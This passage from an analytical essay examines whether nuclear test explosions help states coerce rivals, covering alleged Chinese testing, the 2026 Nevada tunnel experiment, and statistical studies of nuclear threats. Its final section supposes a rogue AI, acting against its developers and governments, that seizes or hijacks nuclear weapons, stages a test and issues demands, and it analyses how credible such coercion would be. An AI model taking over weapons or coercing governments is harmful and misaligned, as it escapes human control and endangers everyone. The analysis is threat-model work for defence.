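| Shagan, Kazakhstan | about 5 tons | about 380 tons |
| Granite, Nevada and the Algerian Sahara | about 47 tons | about 3,300 tons |

Seismologists have usually treated Lop Nur, China's test site, more like Shagan than Nevada, so the first row is probably the better guide. Its estimate is still very uncertain, because both formulas come from much larger explosions and a cavity in hard rock may muffle a blast less than one in salt. The calculation shows that a test of a few hundred tons could have produced a magnitude 2.75 signal, but so could a small earthquake or an ordinary blast.

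Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, said it had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test. The network's detection threshold is about 500 tons, so it could have missed a smaller Chinese test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked for other evidence and found no proof of an explosion. Its satellite images showed no unusual activity at Lop Nur. Yeaw's case is strongest if American agencies hold secret evidence that he did not mention. On the public evidence, China may have tested, but nobody outside those agencies can be confident that it did.

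### Why a secret test is a poor signal

If the American accusation is true, China's scientists could have learned something useful about a warhead's physics or its safety in an accident, but the explosion could not have worked as a demonstration test. A test can influence an adversary this way only if the adversary notices the explosion, recognises it as nuclear and understands that the tester wanted it to be seen. China allegedly muffled the blast and has denied it ever since, and Washington made its accusation more than five years later.

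A government could try to send a rival a private message by setting off a nuclear explosion just large enough for the rival's intelligence agency to detect. But it could not be sure that the agency would notice the explosion or that the analysts would agree on what they had seen. It also could not confirm the message without admitting to the test. The rival's leaders might conclude that they had caught someone cheating and respond to that instead.

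An earlier case of this kind occurred near South Africa on 22 September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, a pattern typical of a nuclear explosion in the air. A White House panel concluded the signal was probably not nuclear, but many American intelligence analysts and weapons scientists believed it was. Suspicion has since fallen mainly on Israel. No government has admitted to a test, so none has been able to use it to threaten anyone.

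The United States would face the same choice if it matched the alleged Chinese tests exactly. A secret explosion of a few hundred tons would send no message to Beijing. Announcing the explosion would mean openly breaking a moratorium that China says it is observing. Most governments would probably blame Washington for ending the halt in testing, so the test would be much more damaging politically than the alleged Chinese ones.

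### The tunnel experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. Matthew Napoli, a deputy head of the agency, said its staff had prepared a very large cavity about 1,000 feet down and detonated a very large explosive device in it. They wanted to imitate a muffled nuclear test and learn how to recognise one.

The agency placed seismometers, pressure sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers around the site, and used radioactive tracers in the blast. Gas may seep out of the rock even when the cavity hides most of the seismic signal, so scientists can combine several weak signs of an explosion. They will use the data to check their computer models. NNSA (2026) linked the experiment directly to the alleged Chinese test of 2020.

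Brandon Williams, administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said the United States was "sending a clear message" that it would never be outmatched. Improving the sensors that detect nuclear tests makes more sense as a message than a nuclear explosion would. A government considering a secret test has to weigh the chance of being caught, and better sensors raise that chance. The United States can improve them without breaking the testing moratorium or giving Russia and China a reason to test.

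The experiment did not establish what happened in 2020. It may eventually help scientists reinterpret the recordings from Kazakhstan, but China is unlikely to accept a conclusion based on an American model. Chinese officials could also point out that preparing large underground cavities in Nevada is useful practice for nuclear tests.

### Whether the threat moved Moscow

Russia responded to Trump's order with its own threat. On 5 November 2025 Putin told officials to prepare proposals on possible work towards nuclear tests. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had advised starting preparations for full-scale tests at Novaya Zemlya at once, and said the site could be ready quickly. Russian leaders kept to the position they had stated since 2023, that they would test only if the United States did.

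They were still repeating it a year later. In September 2026 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a "direct threat" to the moratorium, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). She said Russia still respected its own moratorium, which dates from 1990. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, promised "adequate and proportional" countermeasures to any test, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). He thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

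The Russian threat is clearer than the American one. Russia has specified the act that would trigger a test, and the United States can prevent one by doing nothing. This is deterrence, which is usually easier than compellence. The threat may have made some American officials more cautious, although the United States had already gone 33 years without testing when Russia replied to Trump.

Trump's order brought no visible Russian concession. Putin's main offer, that both countries keep to the central limits of New START for a year after it expired, came in September 2025, the month before the order. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. Russia has not given up the Burevestnik or the Poseidon.

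### Whether the threat moved Beijing

An American threat to resume nuclear testing is weak against China because China might benefit if the United States carried it out. China has conducted 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American total, so it has more to learn from new ones. The experts Losey interviewed expected other countries to follow if the United States tested, and to use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. China would still have reasons to regret a new round of testing, because American scientists would learn from it too and India might also resume testing.

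China has shown some willingness to talk. According to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Chinese officials raised the idea of mutual visits to nuclear sites in 2026 meetings with the Americans. The informal, preliminary talks covered visits to weapons laboratories, and the United States was open to including test sites.

Visits could help with the dispute over 2020, since inspectors might place instruments at Lop Nur or look for a cavity. Visits would also let China reassure Washington without confessing to anything. The American accusation, or the threat to match the alleged tests, may therefore have prompted the Chinese idea, but none of CNN's sources made that connection. They described American concern about the growth of China's arsenal and said China still refused to discuss limits on it.

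On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quoted Putin as acknowledging that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

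Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". It notes that the three countries joined Britain and France in making the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, and that the five have discussed nuclear issues regularly since 2010. An analysis in Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, gives the summit slightly more credit. According to Lebanon24's summary of it, Beijing's agreement to discuss nuclear risks in a separate three-way forum is new, because it had long insisted that the two larger powers first reduce their arsenals.

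That is a small change in Chinese diplomacy. China agreed to talk but gave up no weapon, test or plan. Trump had been asking for three-way talks since his first term, and in 2026 he met Xi in person several times, with trade and other disputes also under discussion. China could have agreed to the dialogue to please him, whether or not it believed the United States would test.

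## What the cases and the statistics show together

Demonstration tests have often led to talks, but rarely to a concession that outsiders can trace to the explosion. The table compares the main cases, including two without an explosion. It covers only the first and last of North Korea's six tests. Adding the four in between, which brought no deal, would make testing look less useful.

| Case | Main aim | Demand | Punishment | Counter-buildup | After one year | After five years | After ten years | Strongest rival explanation |
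|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Bikini, 1946 | Measure damage to ships | None with the tests | None | Soviet bomb, already under way | Soviet Union still opposes the Baruch Plan | Soviet Union has the bomb | Soviet Union has a megaton-range hydrogen bomb | Stalin's crash programme predated the tests |
| Soviet Union, 50 megatons, 1961 | Look at least equal to the United States | None with the bomb; standing demand over Berlin | Condemnation at the UN | New American tests, studies of giant bombs | Western troops still in West Berlin | Same, plus a partial test ban | Western troops still in West Berlin | For the test ban, the Cuban missile crisis |
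| India, 1998 | Security and prestige | None | American sanctions, delayed loans | Pakistani tests, then a larger Pakistani arsenal | Some sanctions eased; fighting at Kargil | Test sanctions over | Nuclear trade deal almost complete | India's market and China's rise |
| Pakistan, 1998 | Match India, satisfy opinion at home | None | American sanctions, delayed loans | Larger Indian arsenal | Some sanctions eased; fighting at Kargil | Test sanctions over | No nuclear trade deal | For the end of sanctions, the war in Afghanistan |
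| North Korea, 2006 | End American "hostile policy" | Standing, no deadline | UN sanctions | Missile defences, mostly after later tests | $25 million back, some fuel oil | Deal dead, second test | Four more tests, heavier sanctions | Return to a bargain of 2005 |
| North Korea, 2017 | Prove a bomb for a long-range missile | Standing, no deadline | Severe UN sanctions | Heavier South Korean warheads, closer allied planning | Singapore summit, American exercises suspended | No UN sanctions relief | Not until 2027 | A new American president |
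| South Africa, reopened shaft, 1987–88 | Be ready to test | None | None | None known | Settlement over Angola and Namibia | Arsenal dismantled | No arsenal | American mediation, Soviet retrenchment |
| United States, Trump's order, 2025 | Match alleged foreign tests | Unclear | None | Russian planning for tests | No explosion, no Russian concession | Not until 2030 | Not until 2035 | For talks with China, trade and personal diplomacy |

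### What the testers gained

North Korea came closest to compelling another government by testing, with the return of its frozen money in 2007 and the suspended exercises in 2018. Nothing comparable followed the other tests.

Testers have had more success in getting talks. The other side gives up little by talking, and a government that faces a new nuclear power has its own reasons to want talks. Testers have also slowly gained some acceptance of their arsenals, India from the United States and North Korea from Russia.

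Much of what states that tested nuclear weapons later received was only the lifting of penalties imposed for the tests, so any estimate of a test's benefits has to subtract those penalties.

India's larger economy helped it absorb the punishment better than Pakistan or North Korea did. But its size did not prevent its long exclusion from nuclear trade after its 1974 test. In all three cases, the punishment ended or weakened when a great power needed the country that had tested, and a government planning a test cannot count on that.

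The effect on deterrence is less clear. Nobody has tried to conquer India, Pakistan or North Korea since they tested, but nobody had tried in the two decades before that either. India's tests did not stop Pakistan's soldiers from crossing into Kargil a year later.

### Sechser and Fuhrmann's 210 threats

Eight cases cannot establish how well nuclear coercion works in general, so political scientists have turned to larger sets of cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each, at least one state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force, in words or through actions such as troop manoeuvres. Sechser and Fuhrmann left out demands between states already at war. Some threats came from several governments at once, which gives 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about 50 of these pairs.

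Sechser and Fuhrmann rejected older data sets because these mostly record crises without threats. One widely used collection counts the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the Americans had demanded nothing from Moscow. It also fails to separate coercion from conquest. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War, but its threat had failed, because Iraq left Kuwait only after losing the war. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

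| Comparison | Success rate, nuclear challengers | Success rate, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other pairs) |
| Estimate with other factors held equal | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Same, against non-nuclear targets | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The other factors include conventional strength, the issue at stake and past conflict between the two states. Once the model controls for them, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so the study does not show that nuclear weapons weaken threats. The result held when the researchers measured nuclear strength in other ways, counted partial compliance as success, or allowed the challenger to use limited force.

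Kyle Beardsley, a political scientist who reviewed the book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), points out that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. In a rough calculation that treats each threat as an independent case, the raw success rates are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with anything from a disadvantage of about 25 percentage points for nuclear challengers to an advantage of one or two. A large average advantage is therefore unlikely, unless nuclear states take on much harder cases. But an average could hide a strong effect in a few crises.

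Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states take on harder cases and found that 51 percent of the demands from nuclear challengers concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. Several of the nuclear challengers' failures were over things the target could easily have given up. North Korea held the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, a captured American spy ship, and Iran held American embassy staff. Releasing them would not have made either country less safe.

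Beardsley also objects that a state may ask for more as it becomes stronger, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose a non-nuclear state asks for a concession worth 10 and gets it half the time, while a nuclear state asks for 30 and also gets it half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the nuclear state gains three times as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states do not generally make larger demands. But their evidence mainly concerns the kind of issue, and demands for a border village and for a province both count as territory.

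Beardsley also suspects that ambitious states, or states that have struggled to coerce others, are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Their low success rate might then reflect these traits. The two researchers think fear of other countries' nuclear threats was usually a stronger motive for building the weapons, as in Mao's China, but they accept that the question needs more research.

### Territorial disputes

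States can also win concessions without making a formal threat, so Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Perkovich (2017) reports in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, that nuclear states won concessions in negotiations at a rate of 35 percent and other states at 36 percent. Nuclear states also fought 23 military confrontations in seven disputes after 1945, and made no major territorial gain in 70 percent of those confrontations.

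These figures count against the idea that a nuclear arsenal quietly improves every negotiation. But if some nuclear states push harder and others push less, their average could look much like that of states without nuclear weapons. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that nuclear weapons can make a government secure enough to drop a claim, because it no longer needs the land for its defence.

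### Tests as nuclear threats

In most of the threats and disputes in these two collections, the challenger never mentioned nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore also studied crises that did involve nuclear threats. In their *Roadmap for Part III* (2017), they count four kinds of action as a nuclear threat: threatening to use nuclear weapons, putting them on alert, deploying them, and testing nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. A test can help qualify a dispute for their list, but they add that such actions do not by themselves make a serious nuclear crisis.

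In *Brinkmanship Busts*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 19 crises. Nuclear coercion plainly failed in nine of them. They report that the targets doubted all nine threats to some extent, and that governments sometimes misread nuclear signals or missed them altogether. The other ten were supposed successes, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann found none of these unequivocal, and saw little sign that nuclear blackmail had worked since the Soviet Union collapsed.

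One of the nine failures began with a demonstration test. After its third nuclear test, in February 2013, North Korea threatened to strike South Korea and the United States with "lighter and smaller nukes", according to the Cato Institute's *Calm Down about North Korea's Nukes*. It wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions and the allies to cut back their exercises, but neither happened. This is about the closest case on record to a test followed by a nuclear threat and a specific demand.

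The political scientist Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the 2020 roundtable, thinks the evidence is too thin for a sweeping conclusion. Governments have rarely made overt nuclear threats, and when they have, it is hard to tell how much the threats influenced the target. He also notes that the book concedes some apparent successes. Nuclear danger probably played some part in the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba, and Israel's nuclear moves during the 1973 war may have contributed to the American decision to resupply it. Reiter concludes that nuclear coercion may work in rare cases, when the stakes are very high and the demand is to undo a recent change.

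Sechser and Fuhrmann respond that they studied hundreds of threats and disputes from almost the whole nuclear age. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks merely owning a bomb makes a state more persuasive, but it is weak on threats that actually involved the bomb, because they have only 19 such cases. Reiter is right about those cases, and demonstration tests are even rarer.

The authors do agree with him that nuclear blackmail could work under narrow conditions. They think it would be more believable from a country whose conventional forces were weak and whose survival was at stake. North Korea fits that description better than any other country that has tested nuclear weapons, so its modest gains may be about the most that a weak state can expect.

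### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) uses a stricter definition, including a case only if a nuclear state demanded a change from its adversary and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. Downes and Glaser find ten such threats in nine crises since 1945 and judge that three succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in August 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. That is a 30 percent success rate, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

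Two of Downes and Glaser's seven failures rest on Soviet tests. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and 1961 that the Western powers leave West Berlin, and Downes and Glaser treat the Soviet tests of those years as tacit threats in support of the demand. For 1958 they count more than 20 explosions that autumn, together with nuclear missiles in East Germany, and for 1961 about 50 explosions that autumn, including the 50-megaton bomb. The Western powers stayed in West Berlin both times.

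The coding for 1958 is doubtful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all hurrying to finish tests before a moratorium that autumn, and Khrushchev did not raise his demand over Berlin until November. The tests came mostly before the demand and had an obvious technical motive, so they are weak evidence about coercion. The 1961 tests are better evidence, because Khrushchev was openly using them to impress the West during the dispute.

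Downes and Glaser also leave out the North Korean threats of 2013, 2016 and 2017, which they regard as deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann had counted the 2013 threat as failed compellence. Counting all three as failures would lower the success rate from 30 to 23 percent, so the result depends partly on a judgement about what Pyongyang wanted.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) distinguish threats that the target expected from threats that surprised it. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can back down early. If it stays in the dispute, it has probably already decided to accept the danger, so pointing to the weapons again adds little. A target that had not considered nuclear weapons has to rethink its position and may give way if the other side is far stronger.

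If they are right, a demonstration test should be most effective when it reveals a weapon that nobody expected. No test since 1945 has been much of a surprise in that sense. Outsiders had assumed for years that India and Pakistan could build a bomb, and North Korea announced its first test six days in advance. A test's timing or size can still surprise people, but the targets had long taken the weapon itself into account.

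### Kroenig on nuclear superiority

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear coercion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent can run greater risks in a crisis because it would suffer less if war came. He studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the superior side was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter based on the same number of pairs, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

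In an online exchange about Kroenig's article, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side had won only ten of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to Kroenig because, by their own table, eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The superior side therefore won ten of the 12 crises that had a winner. A fair coin tossed 12 times would land heads at least ten times in only about one of every 50 attempts.

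Their other objection, that many of the victories had little to do with nuclear compellence, is stronger. The list includes the Congo rescue of 1964, and it credits the United States with a win in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when it was trying to prevent an attack by China. States with more nuclear weapons also tend to have better armies and navies, which could explain some of the wins. Kroenig's model tries to allow for conventional strength, but 20 crises provide little data for doing so.

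Kroenig also criticized their data. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath their reply, he pointed out that some of their supplementary results made weaker states look better at coercion than stronger ones, which he found impossible to believe. Selection might explain this, since weak states may make threats only when they expect to win. Or the data might be faulty, as he thinks.

Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and called his result "extremely unrobust". They found that it depended heavily on how he classified particular crises and on his statistical model, and that he had understated the uncertainty. They pointed instead to the value of forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines four crises that supporters of superiority usually cite, from Cuba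 to Kargil, and rejects the supporters' reading of them.

Kroenig's theory would give little support to demonstration tests even if it were correct. Superiority in his study depends on how many weapons a state has, and a test uses one up. Testing could help a state build a larger arsenal later, but the explosion would not immediately improve the nuclear balance. The only one of his 20 crises that is about tests, India and Pakistan in 1998, has no winner.

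### Separating the test from the bomb

None of these studies separates the effect of testing a bomb from that of having one. Sechser and Fuhrmann's two large datasets compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, and Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. Downes and Glaser include tests among other kinds of threat, but two cases over the same city are too few to isolate the effect of testing.

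Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of successes and failures allow a crude comparison because they count Israel and South Africa as nuclear states, although neither had openly tested. These two countries account for 11 of the 41 failed threats by nuclear challengers and none of the ten successes.

| Nuclear challengers | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and South Africa (no open test) | 0 | 11 |
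| China and India (tested) | 0 | 4 |
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain and France (tested) | 10 | 26 |

This pattern reflects the strength of great powers more than the effect of testing. States that had tested succeeded in a quarter of their attempts, but all the successes belong to four powers with strong conventional forces and, in most cases, many allies. China and India failed every time despite having tested. South Africa, which had not tested, had also kept its bombs secret from the neighbours it was threatening.

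A better study would follow the same dispute before and after a test. Sechser and Fuhrmann did something similar for possession, with disputes already under way when one side acquired nuclear weapons. Kashmir would be an obvious case for studying tests. Pakistan had an untested bomb for about ten years before 1998 and has had a tested one since, and India has not given up the territory in either period. But this is only one case, and India tested in the same month as Pakistan.

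The data would also need to be newer. Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset of threats ends in 2001 and their dataset of territorial disputes ends in 1995, so neither covers North Korea's years as a nuclear power.

### Why the evidence is so hard to interpret

Only three states have tested since 1996, and each had several reasons. An Indian test that pleased voters, gave scientists data and worried China cannot isolate the effect of any one motive. If relations with Washington later improved, a researcher has to decide which motive to link to the improvement and whether it would have happened anyway.

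Governments also tend to test when they are already in difficulty. North Korea tested in 2006 after a year of financial sanctions and a failed attempt to open talks. Unusually bad relations often improve somewhat without a test, so comparing the weeks before a test with the year after it will tend to make the test look more effective than it was. The opposite bias is also possible. If isolated governments are more likely to test, their poor results may come from isolation rather than from testing.

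Most states that tested did not say what they wanted in return. Without a demand, researchers cannot count compliance, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's main dataset excludes such cases by design. The lack of a demand also makes it easy to describe whatever happened next as the aim. India's supporters can present the 2008 nuclear deal as the reward for the 1998 tests, although India did not ask for it when it tested.

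Experts who study the same crisis disagree about its outcome. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the Soviet demand that China join border talks in 1969 as a failure because some fighting came first, but in their case study they call it apparently successful. Kroenig used a data set that records the crisis as a stalemate, but he changed the outcome to a Soviet victory. One such decision matters a lot in a collection of ten threats but hardly at all in one of 200. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises also work in different ways, so results will vary with the cases a researcher selects.

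Some successes may be invisible, because a government might quietly give something up for fear of a nuclear threat that nobody has made yet. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened, since a concession large enough to be worth nuclear blackmail would be hard to hide, and a target would usually do better to wait for the threat. Their reasoning is sensible for compellence but does not work for deterrence, where success means that nothing happens.

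Since 1998, India, Pakistan and North Korea have together spent about 77 years as states that have tested nuclear weapons. Suppose that each would have faced a 1 percent chance of invasion every year without a test, and that testing cut this to 0.5 percent. The chance of seeing no invasion in 77 years would be 46 percent without tests and 68 percent with them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that tests halve the risk or do nothing should now put the chance that they halve it at about 60 percent. Almost three decades without an invasion are therefore only mild evidence that tests reduce the risk, though the effect would be very valuable if it were real.

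### Whether the later testers profited

Rabinowitz argued in 2010 that India, Pakistan and North Korea had benefited from testing. At the time, India's nuclear deal was two years old and the sanctions on North Korea were still mild. We can judge that argument better now in light of later events.

India's position still looks good because it has kept the trade deal, though it got that deal mostly for reasons other than the tests. If India meant the tests to make it safer from China or Pakistan, they have not obviously done so. Both neighbours have enlarged their arsenals, and India fought Pakistan again in May 2025.

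Pakistan gained the least. It proved that it could answer India, but its tests led to a financial crisis and it got no nuclear deal afterward. Its weapons probably limit what India will risk in a war, but they probably did so before 1998 as well.

North Korea's record since 2010 is the strongest evidence against Rabinowitz's argument. The country lost most of its export income, and relief eventually came in return for helping Russia, not for testing. Rabinowitz was right that testing under sanctions would convince others that North Korea was determined to keep its weapons. But that belief made Washington less willing to offer concessions for promises of disarmament, and gave North Korea's neighbours a reason to prepare for a permanent threat.

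She had recommended long-lasting punishment. North Korea has not tested since the sanctions became severe in 2017, which fits her advice, though Kim said at the time that he had finished his programme. Russia's help to North Korea since 2022 shows how hard it is to sustain such pressure once a permanent member of the Security Council wants something from the country that tested.

The three testers still have their arsenals, and none has been invaded. But testing benefited them only if they would be worse off with untested bombs. The best comparison is Israel, which has kept its arsenal and American support since 1969 without openly testing, and has never faced sanctions for a test.

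## What an AI could and could not prove by a test explosion

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) system, acting against its developers and governments, claims to control nuclear weapons. It explodes one where nobody is harmed and then makes a demand. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has ever controlled a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons.

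A government that received such a demand would have to judge it quickly. The history of state tests would help only partly, because an explosion leaves open several questions about an AI that hardly arise with a state.

### Five things a government would have to believe

When North Korea tested a nuclear device in a tunnel in 2006, it was clear who had set it off and that the government would still have its plutonium a week later. If an AI carried out a test, a government would have to establish who was responsible and whether the AI would keep its nuclear material before considering its demand.

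| What the government has to believe | What the explosion adds | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | Strong proof for that device | For a stolen weapon, its owner's test record |
| The AI fired it, and not a state or a human group | Little | The owner's count of its weapons and an investigation at the site |
| The AI holds more weapons | Some, but uncertain | The owner's count |
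| It will still hold them tomorrow | Nothing, and possibly the reverse | Knowledge of how it controls them |
| It will not use them if the government obeys | Nothing | A record of kept promises |

The explosion is better evidence of the AI's capability than of anything else, but capability may be what the government doubted least. If the weapon came from the arsenal of an established nuclear power, that country's own tests had already shown that the design worked. The government would learn much more from the explosion if nobody knew where the device had come from.

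Establishing who fired the bomb is much harder. Monitoring stations can locate and measure the explosion, and radioactive debris may provide clues about whose material the bomb contained, but neither identifies who gave the order. No government has ever admitted responsibility for the double flash that a US satellite detected in 1979.

A claim of responsibility would not prove that an AI caused the explosion. A state might test a device and blame an AI to escape sanctions. Human conspirators might pose as an AI to hide their identity. An AI might also take credit for someone else's explosion. If the claimant had announced the time and place beforehand, the government could rule out a claim invented afterwards, but human conspirators would have known the time and place too.

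The state that owned the weapon could count its remaining weapons and question their guards. Other governments would have to rely on that state's word, and it might deny the loss out of embarrassment or blame an AI for its own negligence.

A single explosion also gives little evidence of how many weapons remain, because it uses one up. A demonstration in 1945 would have had the same drawback. An AI with only one bomb would have none left after a test, so it would have more reason not to test than an AI with several.

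In a hypothetical example, a government thinks there is a one in three chance that the AI has several weapons rather than just one. It thinks an AI with several weapons would have an 80% chance of staging a test, and an AI with only one would have a 40% chance. A test should then raise its estimate that the AI has several to one in two. A second explosion would be better evidence of a larger stock but would also use up another weapon.

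### The French test of April 1961

Using a nuclear weapon requires both possession of it and the obedience of the people who operate it. Possession and obedience were nearly separated in French Algeria in 1961.

France was preparing its fourth nuclear test, *Gerboise verte*, near Reggane in the Sahara when four generals who opposed Algerian independence revolted against President Charles de Gaulle on 21 April and took control of Algiers. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), the rebels wanted General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test grounds, to give them control of the device, and he refused. France detonated the device on 25 April, when the revolt was nearly over.

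In the best-known version of the story, French scientists rushed the test to keep a working bomb away from the rebels. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces this version to a two-page 1968 article by Donald Brennan, who relied largely on one participant he called "Dr. X". RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) announced a book on the same question and on what might happen if a nuclear state faced a revolt today.

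Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the first detailed study of the episode, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. Jadaliyya (2022), an online magazine about the Middle East, summarises his findings. The test site's leaders received conflicting instructions from Paris and from rebel-held Algiers about whether to go ahead. The revolt led them to fire sooner than they otherwise would have, despite unfavourable weather and worries that they had not prepared enough. Tertrais concludes that the timing was "at least partly political", but he found no evidence that the rebels seriously intended to seize the bomb or the site. This finding is hard to reconcile with the demand Thiry is said to have refused, unless the rebels made it without much conviction.

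Tertrais also suggested, in the draft that Arms Control Wonk reviewed, that de Gaulle wanted the test to show the French public, the army and the world that he was still in charge, which would make it a demonstration aimed partly at his own generals.

The explosion yielded less than one kiloton, although its designers had expected between 6 and 18. Some scholars have claimed that the scientists deliberately weakened the device, but Tertrais found no evidence for this. An outsider who knew only the yield could not have told whether the cause was a design fault, haste or sabotage.

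Thiry's staff had the device throughout the revolt, while the government in Paris and the rebels in Algiers each tried to command them. Only someone who knew what each side had ordered could tell from the test that the staff had sided with Paris. Foreign instruments would have recorded the same explosion if Thiry had fired the device for the rebels.

The Soviet Union had a similar crisis thirty years later, during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. At one point the plotters held all three of the briefcases that Soviet leaders carried for authorising a nuclear launch. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, the chiefs of the three strategic services, who controlled the forces, then refused to work with the plotters and cut them off from the nuclear command system.

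A test explosion would show that people or machines had done what the AI wanted on one occasion. A government facing an armed AI would still have to ask whether they would do so with each of the other weapons the AI claimed to control. Crews and guards elsewhere might refuse its orders, and once they knew about the explosion, they would watch for false orders.

### The disclosure problem

If an AI controlled weapons only through someone else's command system, a demonstration would alert the owner to the intrusion.

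*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines this difficulty through a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states, one of which has secretly interfered with the other's nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Nuclear weapons deter because an opponent can see them and becomes more careful, but secret access lasts only as long as the victim does not know about it. If the intruder reveals the access to win the crisis, the victim can remove it. If the intruder keeps quiet, both sides stand firm, the victim because it trusts its weapons and the intruder because it expects them to fail. Each side then underestimates the risk it is running, and war becomes more likely.

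The problem would be worse for an AI. The two states in Gartzke and Lindsay's crisis have nuclear arsenals to fall back on, whereas an AI that relied on stolen access might have nothing else. Its explosion would also reveal more than a verbal claim, since the owner would soon know which weapon had gone off. The owner could then disconnect its other weapons or take them out of service without knowing how the AI had gained control, although it would want to find out before returning them to service.

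Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, ask when states reveal secret military capabilities and when they hide them. Revealing a capability can bring political advantage but can also make it useless in war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Stolen access to nuclear weapons would probably meet neither condition, because it would be hard to replace and the weapons' owner would have many ways to respond.

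Keeping the access secret would preserve it but would not influence anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The Soviets have not yet told anyone about the device, so it fails to deter the attack that sets it off.

The government might also find and repair one weakness, then wrongly conclude that the AI had lost all its weapons when it still had another way in. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, warns that overconfidence in cyber operations encourages more aggressive attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. A government that was too confident in its repairs could take similar risks with an AI.

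The same study finds that governments with vulnerable command systems may give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire, or automate part of the process, and that this could lead to accidental nuclear use. If governments reacted to an AI's test this way, their counter-buildup would leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch.

### Weapons the AI physically holds

The disclosure problem is smaller if the AI physically holds the weapons, for example in a place guarded by machines or people that obey it. To disarm the AI, the government would have to find the weapons and seize or destroy them, as it would with a hostile state's arsenal. It could no longer do so by repairing a computer system or changing its own procedures.

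An AI would be in a weaker position than most states, however. North Korea can move its warheads around a country that its army controls, while an AI would have to keep its weapons on territory that some government controls or could search. A test would also give investigators a place and time from which to start tracing the people, vehicles and purchases involved.

The table gives invented estimates for a government that doubts the AI's claim before the test and mostly accepts it afterwards. Each estimate assumes that the ones above it are true.

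| The government's estimate | Before a test | After a test, stolen access | After a test, weapons physically held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The AI controls it, or controlled the one that exploded | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The AI has a weapon left | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
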